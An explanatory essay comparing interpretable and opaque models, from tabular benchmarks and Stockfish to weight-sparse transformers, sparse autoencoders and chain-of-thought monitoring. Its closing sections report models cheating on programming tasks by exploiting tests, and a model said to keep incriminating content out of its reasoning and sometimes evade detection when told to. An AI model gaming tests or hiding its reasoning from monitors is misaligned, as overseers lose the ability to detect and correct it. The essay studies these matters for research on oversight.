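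The strongest opaque competitors are now neural networks trained in advance on many other tables. Such a network takes in a whole new table and fills in the missing outcomes without further training. TabPFNv2, an early example, beat everything else by a large margin on the 33 TabArena datasets small enough for it. *TabPFN-3* (2026), written by the model's developers, reports that their newest model beats all others on the full benchmark, including tuned blends. It also reports that a version which does extra computation for each prediction leads every competitor from outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, which would mean winning on about three datasets in four. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a smaller advantage for TabPFN over XGBoost across 49 classification datasets, with average scores of 0.854 and 0.828.

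People know little about how these networks reach their predictions, although *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports some recognisable structure inside one. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), Miftachov, Charron and Valentin made such a network partly understandable by replacing its last step with a weighted average of past outcomes. If the network gives a weight of 0.5 to a past borrower who defaulted, and weights of 0.3 and 0.2 to two who repaid, the predicted risk of default is 50%. A loan officer can look up all three borrowers and check the average, but can't check why the network gave those three borrowers weight. On 55 datasets, this version did as well as existing models of its kind.

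### When the gap closes, and what a readable curve means

Additive models fall behind when the outcome depends on many columns at once, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes, and they compete best on small tables. Suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on, and the switches are set at random. Knowing the positions of one or two switches leaves the chance of failure at 50%, so an additive model that uses columns only singly or in pairs does no better than guessing. A readable decision tree with eight leaves gets every case right. One kind of readable model can therefore do poorly where another does well, but someone has to find the kind that fits.

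Noise also closes the gap between understandable and opaque models, for the reasons Semenova and colleagues gave, and so do columns that people have prepared well. The FICO data met all of these conditions.

John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, warns that different sets of readable curves can produce the same predictions. In the bus model, suppose that stops are always half a kilometre apart. Then "2 minutes per stop" and "4 minutes per kilometre" fit the data equally well. But if the company adds a stop without lengthening the route, the first predicts two more minutes and the second predicts no change. A person can therefore understand either model fully and still be wrong about what affects a bus's travel time. Even so, experts can catch absurd curves when they can see them, as doctors did with a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective.

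The large benchmarks classed models as understandable based on their form, without testing whether anybody understood them. There is reason to doubt that lay readers would. A linear model with eight visible weights confused people in an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and the FICO model has 23 columns. The benchmarks fit the expert threshold better, because an analyst could examine every curve of a typical EBM in a few days.

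### Stockfish before and after its neural network

Chess allows a cleaner test, because developers replaced a readable part of a program with an opaque one and left the rest in place. The program, Stockfish, is one of the strongest chess engines in the world. It has two main parts, a search and an evaluation.

The search goes through the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, assuming that each side picks its best move. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice. Suppose one move leaves the engine at least half a pawn ahead. If the search finds a reply to another move that leaves the engine a pawn behind, it can drop that move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they could only make the move worse.

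Few searches reach the end of the game, so the engine needs an evaluation, a number that estimates how good a position is when the search stops there. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this number from chess concepts, such as how many pieces each side has and how exposed the kings are. Experts wrote the formulas by hand and tuned them using large numbers of test games. This version was already far stronger than any human, and people could say what each of its parts did, as they could with Deep Blue.

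In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network as an alternative way to evaluate positions. It takes basic inputs and was trained on millions of positions that had been evaluated by searches of moderate depth. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two matches between the engine with the network and the engine without it. In 60,000 fast games, the engine with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which gave it 63% of the points and a lead of 93 Elo. In 40,000 slower games on more powerful hardware, its lead was 89 Elo.

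Both sides had the same amount of time, so these figures show how much playing strength the readable evaluation loses when running time is equal. They don't count the compute used to train the network. The network was slower to calculate, and according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the new engine examined about half as many positions per second, so its better evaluation more than made up for the lost search.

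For a while, the best version of Stockfish evaluated positions partly with readable handwritten formulas and partly with the opaque network. The Chess Programming Wiki describes a change from the same month that used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the faster handwritten formulas otherwise, which gained about 20 Elo. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) reported that the official release in September was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor.

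The Stockfish team credits the gains in version 14 to better network design and training, with help from the developers of Leela Chess Zero, another engine with a neural network. Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to a passage from Stockfish's wiki in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*. With that gap, the engine using the network should take about 81% of the points. The gap may have nearly tripled in three years, but the wiki passage doesn't give the test conditions, so the two figures may not be comparable.

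People still understand the search, within limits. A programmer can explain what each part does and, given any set of evaluations, work out which move it would choose in a small example. But the developers have added many shortcuts, and they keep those that help the engine win more test games, even if nobody can fully explain why they help. The network is opaque, because people generally can't say why it rates one quiet position above another. The search relies on the network's evaluations throughout, so nobody fully understands the engine's choice of move, although most of its code is readable.

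### Why these results don't settle the matter for language

Lending and chess both suit understandable systems unusually well. Their inputs are things that people already have words for, such as late payments or knights, and success is easy to measure many times over. Bankers and chess players had also spent decades working out useful concepts before anybody trained a neural network. Even so, opaque systems pulled ahead in chess and on many of the TabArena datasets, and their lead grew as people put more work into both kinds of system. Opaque systems did not pull ahead on the FICO data, probably because it was so noisy that there was little more for them to learn.

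Text has no columns with a fixed meaning. The word "bank" affects what comes next in one way after "river" and in another after "savings", and the rest of the page can change its effect again. An additive model could include a term for each pair of positions in the text. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each term would have 2.5 billion entries, and the model would still miss every effect that depends on three words together.

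Stockfish's readable search also depends on exact rules, which let a program list every legal move and compute the resulting position. Nobody can list every possible step in diagnosing a patient or negotiating a treaty, or know exactly what would follow from each. Formal mathematics is closer to chess because a program can check each step of a proof, but a readable checker does not show how an opaque model chose the step.

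The chess result is also weaker evidence against understandable systems than it looks, because it shows only that handwritten formulas lost to a trained network. The developers were trying to win games and did not set out to train an evaluation that people could read, so we can infer little from the matches about how strong one might be. In language, nobody has written formulas that predict text nearly as well as a large network, so an understandable competitor would have to be trained.

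## Language models with most connections removed

OpenAI researchers have trained small language models that are easier to understand than ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training. A weight of zero is a missing connection, so each unit in the trained network exchanges information with only a few others. Gao and colleagues set a firm limit on the number of nonzero weights, whereas Daniel Filan had suggested adding a penalty to the loss.

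Ordinary language models are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero. One unit in a dense model often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is often spread over many units. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections by representing more concepts than it has units. Limiting the number of connections discourages spreading a concept over many units, because that uses up connections the model needs elsewhere.

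### Training the models and finding circuits

The models are transformers, the standard type of network for language, and resemble OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. They learn to predict Python code. Training works as it did for the bus model, except that after every update, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If an update leaves four weights at 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.03, and only two can be kept, they become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The number of weights kept usually shrinks over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

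Gao and colleagues exempted one component from the limit, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the most recent token. The table has about 4.2 million entries, one for each ordered pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary. Anyone can look up what an entry means, and with the table in place, the sparse part of the model doesn't have to memorise which tokens commonly follow each other.

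Having few connections doesn't by itself make a network understandable, so Gao and colleagues also needed a measure of understandability. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit here consists of nodes, the smallest units in the network, and edges, the nonzero weights that join them.

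To find a circuit, a program prunes the model by freezing nodes at their average value over the training text, so that they no longer respond to the input. It searches for the smallest set of working nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, at which the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 86%. The measure of understandability is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges left. A geometric mean keeps one large circuit from dominating the result. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, it is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

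Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. When the researchers froze only the nodes in a circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so it depended on those nodes.

### How a sparse model closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. One of the sparse models picks the matching closing mark using a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges.

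In the model's first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the text. At the current token, the head forms a number called a query. Every earlier token has a key, which the head multiplies by the query to give that token a score. Tokens with higher scores get a larger share of the head's attention. Each token also has a value, and the head adds up the values, weighted by those shares.

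In this circuit, the neuron that detects any quotation mark supplies the key, and the neuron that distinguishes double marks from single ones supplies the value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opening mark scores 5 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. Attention gives each token a weight of e raised to its score, which is about 148 for the mark and 1 for each other token, so the mark gets 88% of the attention. If the mark's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88. The model closes with a double mark if the output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

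The query hardly varies, so the explanation treats it as a constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value throughout the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel together have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Any of the other 32 that matter must serve another purpose. Only some of the circuit's nodes have exactly the same meaning across all the training text.

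### A bracket counter and the mistakes it makes

Python lists open and close with square brackets, and a list inside another list may need two closing brackets in a row. Gao and colleagues studied how a sparse model predicts whether one or two come next. A channel first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages the detector's output over the text so far by attending equally to every token. If this average exceeds a threshold in a later head, the model predicts two closing brackets.

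The model therefore measures how common opening brackets are, rather than how many are still open. Anyone who knows this can work out how to make it give a wrong answer. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
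| Long list inside a list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. It closed too few brackets when long lists diluted the average, and too many when a comment contained stray brackets. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar capability, so researchers found a fault in opaque models by studying one they could understand.

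These predictions are the best evidence that the researchers understood something real about the model. Full understanding requires predicting what a model will do on unusual inputs, and they did this, though only for one behaviour. The explanation was also less complete than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out another 59 nodes with 1,217 edges between them. They had also removed some parts by hand because those parts seemed redundant, and rescaled others to compensate.

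They describe a third circuit only roughly. It tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. It copies the variable's name to the place that defines its type, then later copies the type to where the model uses it.

### What a small circuit does not tell you

Each of the three circuits took roughly one researcher-day to interpret, so the string closer is well within the expert threshold. But Gao and colleagues picked these tasks because they looked simple, so the time is weak evidence of how long a typical behaviour would take. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's announcement of the work, asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles would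 involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Circuit size is also an imperfect measure of how easy a circuit is to understand. A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off than if its exact strength matters, as it does in the bracket counter. Gao and colleagues tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take only two values. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller, but the smaller circuits generally performed worse under this restriction. Training only for small circuits might therefore produce circuits with fewer parts, each harder to describe.

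More training data created another conflict. It lowered the model's loss, as it usually does, but generally made the circuits larger.

### The price, in compute and in years

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same capability. If a dense model costs $1 million to train and one cent per answer, a sparse equivalent would cost $100 million to $1 billion to train and $1 to $10 per answer.

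The training cost can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose the compute that laboratories use to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, the rate that the research group Epoch AI gave in September 2025. The time it takes to grow by a factor of 100 is

ln 100 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 2.9 years

and a factor of 1,000 takes about 4.3 years. If a laboratory spent an entire frontier training budget on a sparse model in late 2026, it would get about the capability that a dense model could reach on a frontier budget from between mid-2022 and early 2024. That dense model would be better than the ones people actually trained in those years, because training methods have improved since.

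Sparse models would not catch up over time, because the best dense models would keep improving too. If compute grew only threefold a year, the delay would be 4.2 to 6.3 years. The sparse model would also still cost far more to run than an equally good dense model.

This calculation extrapolates far beyond the small models that Gao and colleagues measured, and nobody knows whether the penalty for removing connections would grow or shrink with scale. It also assumes that a larger sparse model would still be understandable. The abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

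### Why larger models help but cannot catch up

Widening a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it both more capable and easier to understand. The change adds only zeros, but it creates more places to put each nonzero weight, and the choice of place carries information. Doubling the number of possible places adds about one bit per nonzero weight, so a model with 10 million of them gains about 10 million bits. The same connections are also spread over more units, so each unit has fewer connections for a person to explain.

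The zeros in a sparse model still cost money because a chip's fastest circuits can't skip them. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits designed for multiplying matrices perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and all the other arithmetic circuits together perform about 60 trillion. The fast circuits work on solid rectangular blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly. A programmer can either send the fast circuits blocks that are almost entirely zeros or use the slow circuits on the nonzero weights alone. Gao and colleagues found the slow circuits more efficient once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

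A chip designed for sparse models would do better, but it would need wiring to carry any weight from memory to the right arithmetic circuit. That wiring takes up space that a chip for dense models can use for more arithmetic circuits. Training also requires extra computation, because the program has to calculate updates for the zero weights to determine which should become nonzero again.

Gao and colleagues therefore think that sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, and that training frontier models this way will be infeasible. They do think the inefficiency can be reduced, because many neurons in their models end up doing nothing and because they chose to experiment quickly instead of rebuilding their software for speed. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, have since developed a storage format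 and chip-level programs for irregular sparsity in the layers that hold most of a language model's weights. Better software of this kind could make sparse networks more efficient, but chips would still have an advantage when working on solid blocks.

In a post that shares the paper's title, leogao (2025) says the main hope is to fully interpret a model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and that this could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. This goal is more modest than an understandable frontier model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A sparse equivalent would take 100 to 1,000 times as much at the measured ratio, or between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although better training methods would now reduce these figures.

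### Whether the circuits are really there

Pruning is a search, and it may find a set of nodes that gives the right answers by a method the whole model never uses. Such a circuit would be small and readable but would not faithfully explain how the whole model works.

In 2026 a researcher replicated the work with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but the result on a third was weaker. The researcher then tried pruning on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when". Nothing in English text would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning had in effect trained a new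 behaviour into the model by choosing which nodes to freeze.

Another test used sentences like "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for pruning, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed without using the first name, by picking the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The whole model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it did not rely on this shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning program 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits assigned the correct pronoun almost zero probability when the genders matched, so they were using the shortcut instead of the model's own method.

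Gao and colleagues froze nodes at their averages, but the replication mostly froze them at zero because this produced smaller circuits. Its author suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. These results are evidence against the pruning method, but they leave open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. The evidence for the bracket counter is stronger than for most pruned circuits, because mistakes predicted from it also appeared in the whole model.

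Gao and colleagues had already warned that their circuits did not pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Under that test, if two values of a node mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping them must not affect performance. Replacing a node that is irrelevant according to the explanation with any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either. Freezing a node at its average is an easier test to pass because it involves only one value.

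In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, disabling the circuit barely hurt the model or even helped it, so the circuit was not necessary for the behaviour. About 68% of this model's weights were zero, far fewer than in the sparsest OpenAI models, and Yan and colleagues used the comparison to promote a rival method. The result still shows that training with some sparsity doesn't guarantee circuits that the model depends on.

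### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to determine what each weight does across all the text a model was built to handle, which avoids having to choose tasks. Their automated procedure sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A separate language model then reads those passages and writes a short Python rule for when the weight matters.

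The procedure then tests the rule by restoring the weight on only part of the text. Restoring it where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else must recover at most 25%. The rule may cover no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would pass without explaining anything. For one weight in an OpenAI sparse model, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from", and this rule accounted for essentially all of the weight's effect.

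The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed when tested on text the rule-writing model had not seen. The stricter test requires a weight to pass reliably across ten separate samples. The two story models come from the replication described above, and Pythia-70m is a small dense model trained on general text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
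| OpenAI sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) reports success rates in its abstract of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the easier test. The relative difference is much larger on the stricter test, because most of the dense models' apparent successes depended on which text the researchers sampled.

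The models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, but the percentages changed by up to about 30 points. The rules also depend only on nearby words, so they cannot express a condition such as "inside an unfinished quotation", and some weights may lack a reliable rule for that reason alone. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable rule of this kind, so nobody is close to fully understanding even a small sparse model.

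### Starting from a dense model

Sparse models might also help people understand existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one and connected the two with a bridge at each stage of the calculation. Each bridge converts the activity of one model into the corresponding activity of the other. The goal of training is for a calculation to start in one model, pass through a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same result as the dense model alone.

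The researchers then found the node in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed it, and sent the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training a sparse partner only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, to avoid having to explain everything the dense model does.

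Yan and colleagues make a finished dense model sparse instead of training a separate sparse model. They replace each weight matrix with two matrices that contain mostly zeros and whose product has nearly the same effect. After they trained the remaining weights further, their version of the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the sparse model they had trained from scratch. It needed less than 1% as many tokens, not counting those used to train the dense GPT-2. They also tried the method on a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one matrix at a time.

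In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) removed links between tokens in a complete model with 7 billion weights, but left the weights dense. Each attention head could then draw on far fewer earlier tokens. The model kept 0.44% of its attention links, its loss rose only from 2.24 to 2.29, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. Much of the complexity in how a language model moves information therefore seems unnecessary. But each neuron still has dense connections, so the neurons in these smaller circuits could be as hard to explain as before.

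No one has yet reported a weight-sparse model that is both much larger than OpenAI's and as easy to understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says that it is still hard to keep sparse models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and that sparse training needs substantially more compute than ordinary training.

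## Keeping the opaque model and making its work readable

A laboratory can also keep an opaque model and try to make its work readable. It can replace part of the network with a stand-in that people can read, have the model reason in ordinary text, or ask it for something people can inspect, such as a program or a proof. Because the capable model stays in use, this may sacrifice much less performance than building a model to be readable throughout, but people also understand less of the system.

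### A dictionary for a network's activity

Each layer of a model passes a list of numbers, called its activity, to the next. A sparse autoencoder approximates this list as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. As an invented example, suppose the list is (2, 1, 0.6), and the dictionary has an entry (1, 0, 0.2) that is active in legal documents and an entry (0, 1, 0.1) that is active in French ones. Twice the first entry plus the second gives (2, 1, 0.5). A reader can then describe the activity as "strongly legal, somewhat French", with an error of 0.1 in the last number.

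In a real model the list has thousands of numbers, and the dictionary may have millions of entries, called features. Training adjusts the features so that a few of them at a time reproduce the activity as closely as possible. People, or another language model, name features afterward by looking at the passages in which they are active. If single units are hard to interpret because of superposition, the dictionary should have separate entries for the concepts that the network has packed together.

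To find out what the dictionary misses, researchers replace the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and run the later layers on that. If the model then predicts text worse, it was using some of the information that the autoencoder lost. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an OpenAI paper, did this to GPT-4 with a single autoencoder that had a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold each year, that tenfold difference equals about 1.4 years of growth.

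Earlier papers had used the fraction of loss recovered, a measure that makes the stand-in look better. It compares the stand-in with switching the activity off altogether, which ruins a model's predictions. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 with the activity off, and is 2.5 with the stand-in. The stand-in has then recovered 95% of the loss, but the remaining 0.5 is about six times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's codebase.

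Even a stand-in that lost nothing might not explain the model, because a feature can help to rebuild the model's activity without being a unit that the model uses. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives this as one reason to build named concepts into a model during training, so that it uses them to make its predictions, instead of looking for features afterwards. Gao and colleagues also try to tie the readable version to what the opaque one computes, by building bridges between sparse and dense models.

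### Tracing one answer through the network

Transformers alternate between attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks of neurons, which process each token's information separately. A transcoder imitates one block of neurons by taking the block's input and predicting its output using a few features. If researchers replace every block of neurons with a transcoder, they can follow a chain of features from the prompt to the answer.

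In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to one output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build such a graph. Researchers run a prompt through the model, replace each neuron block with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's error on that prompt. The resulting model matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt. They then hold fixed how strongly each head attends to each token, along with certain scaling factors. This leaves only weighted sums, so they can use calculus to find the size of each feature's direct effect on every later feature.

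The graph treats attention as given, so it doesn't show why a head attended to one token and not another. For example, in the sparse model that closes strings, such a graph would show the head carrying the type of quotation mark forward, but not how the head found the mark.

Error terms are the other gap. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) explains two scores, introduced by Ameisen and Lindsey in 2025, that measure how much of a graph consists of features. Completeness is the share of each step's inputs that come from features or the prompt, weighted by the step's influence. Replacement is the share of paths from prompt to output that never pass through an error term.

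*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features account for 95% of each step, a four-step path avoids the error terms 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. Even when GPT-2 completed "The opposite of 'large' is", the replacement score was only 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the paths ran through something the features didn't explain.

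Some newer stand-ins do better on selected prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a stand-in for a model with 0.6 billion weights chose the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. That figure comes from 50 prompts for each stage of the paper's task, not from general text. The test is also lenient, because two models count as agreeing if both rank "Paris" first, even if one gives it a probability of 90% and the other 40%.

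Images make it easier to see what a stand-in loses. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 neuron blocks of an image generator with stand-ins at once, with no error terms, and ran the result on 512 prompts. The new images kept the originals' composition, object positions and general style. They differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

### Reading internal activity as words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much more drastic simplification in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its Jacobian lens replaces every layer after a chosen point with a single table of weights. To fill in the table, Anthropic measured how small changes in activity at that point affect the words a model produces, immediately or later, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. On a new prompt, the lens gives a ranked list of the words that the activity tends to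 make the model produce.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". Nothing about arithmetic appeared in the copied text. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer part of the activity with the rugby part, the model answered "Rugby".

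The activity that the lens can express in a few words made up at most 10% of the total variation, and typically 6–7% for individual concepts. This small share strongly affects what the model can report. When the researchers swapped only the readable part of one concept for another's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

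Anthropic says that the readable part plays no role in most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts. For example, when the model continued a story in the past tense, the word "past" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when the researchers asked about the story's tense, though the model was using that information in both cases. The lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers and, in its basic form, shows only concepts that fit in a single token.

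Anthropic's researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It lets an expert see some of the ideas involved in one output, and sometimes change them. Other tools are needed to explain how the network got from "nine" to "seven".

### Explanations written by other AI systems

Labelling 16 million features by hand would take 133 person-years at one minute each. A team of 1,000 could finish in under two months, but a minute is barely enough to read a few passages, and the work would have to be repeated for every new model. Researchers therefore often have a language model write the labels, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did for the weights of sparse models, and let a computer test them.

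AI-written labels could count as human understanding if a person who looked one up could predict when the feature will be active and what will change if someone switches it off. A file of labels that nobody has read does not let anybody explain anything, but people can use a description without reading the work it describes. Linux developers and mathematicians do this, and somebody can look inside when a description turns out to be wrong.

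People can test a sample of the labels. If 300 labels chosen at random all pass, probably fewer than 1% of the dictionary's labels are bad. In a dictionary of 16 million labels, up to about 160,000 could still be bad. A random sample is also unlikely to include the few features that matter most to someone looking for a dangerous fault.

An AI checker could test every label, but it adds much less assurance if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose the writer gets 10% of the labels wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of these errors leaves 1% of the labels wrong, while one that makes the same mistakes as the writer might leave nearly all 10%. There is some reason to worry about this, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's success rates depended heavily on which language model wrote the rules.

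AI systems could also condense millions of labels into a 50-page report. People would understand the report, but they would understand the network only as far as the report was accurate. If they cannot check its accuracy themselves, they are trusting one opaque system's account of another. An account they cannot check may still be useful for safety, as the Alignment Research Center hopes unreadable explanations will be, but it does not meet any of the three thresholds for human understanding.

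### How much of the reasoning is in the text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is part of the computation, because the model reads it back and each new token depends on the tokens before it. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of successive steps before it produces a token. Longer calculations have to pass through the text, which gives a reader what *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) calls a "monitoring surface". Shorter calculations can happen without appearing in the text. Claude, for example, worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence.

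*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a set of tests for how much a reader, or monitor, can learn from this text. In some tests, the monitor tries to work out which method the model used to solve a problem. In others, it tries to work out a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task by exploiting the task's tests.

The intervention test, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes step by step, comes closest to testing faithfulness. Researchers change the model's input in a controlled way, measure whether its behaviour changes, then check whether the monitor can find a corresponding change in the reasoning. For example, they might add a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model now chooses B more often, the remark influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should let the monitor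 discover that influence.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains the score that Guan and colleagues use, which is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears no innocent ones.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues examined OpenAI training runs that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. In those runs, the training did not make the chains of thought much less informative.

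A high score means that the text contains enough information to answer the test questions, but the text may still omit some causes of an answer, and the score doesn't show that anybody understands the weights. The monitor in these experiments is usually another language model, because there is too much text for people to read. But a person can read any one passage and check whether the monitor was right about it, which is harder to do with a feature in a dictionary.

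### What readable reasoning costs

Guan and colleagues also found that extra compute can make a model's work more readable. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its text is more informative. Suppose the larger model has a trillion weights and writes 1,000 tokens, while the smaller one has 200 billion weights and needs 10,000 tokens to do equally well. At two operations per weight for each token, the larger model uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the smaller one 4 × 10¹⁵. The more readable answer would then take twice the compute, far below the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models, but it would also provide much less understanding than they do.

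This option is available only if a smaller model can match the larger one. On the hardest tasks, a laboratory might have to accept a worse answer or give up the extra readability.

Reasoning in text may also limit a model's performance because each token holds so little information. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while the activity behind it might be a list of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. Passing every intermediate result through text can discard most of this information, so a developer who cares only about performance has an incentive to let the model do more of its work internally.

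OpenAI may have taken a step in that direction with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses looped transformers, which send activity through the same layers several times before producing a token. This allows more calculation per token without more weights. Several safety experts were alarmed, mostly because they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

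OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and gives lower scores at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

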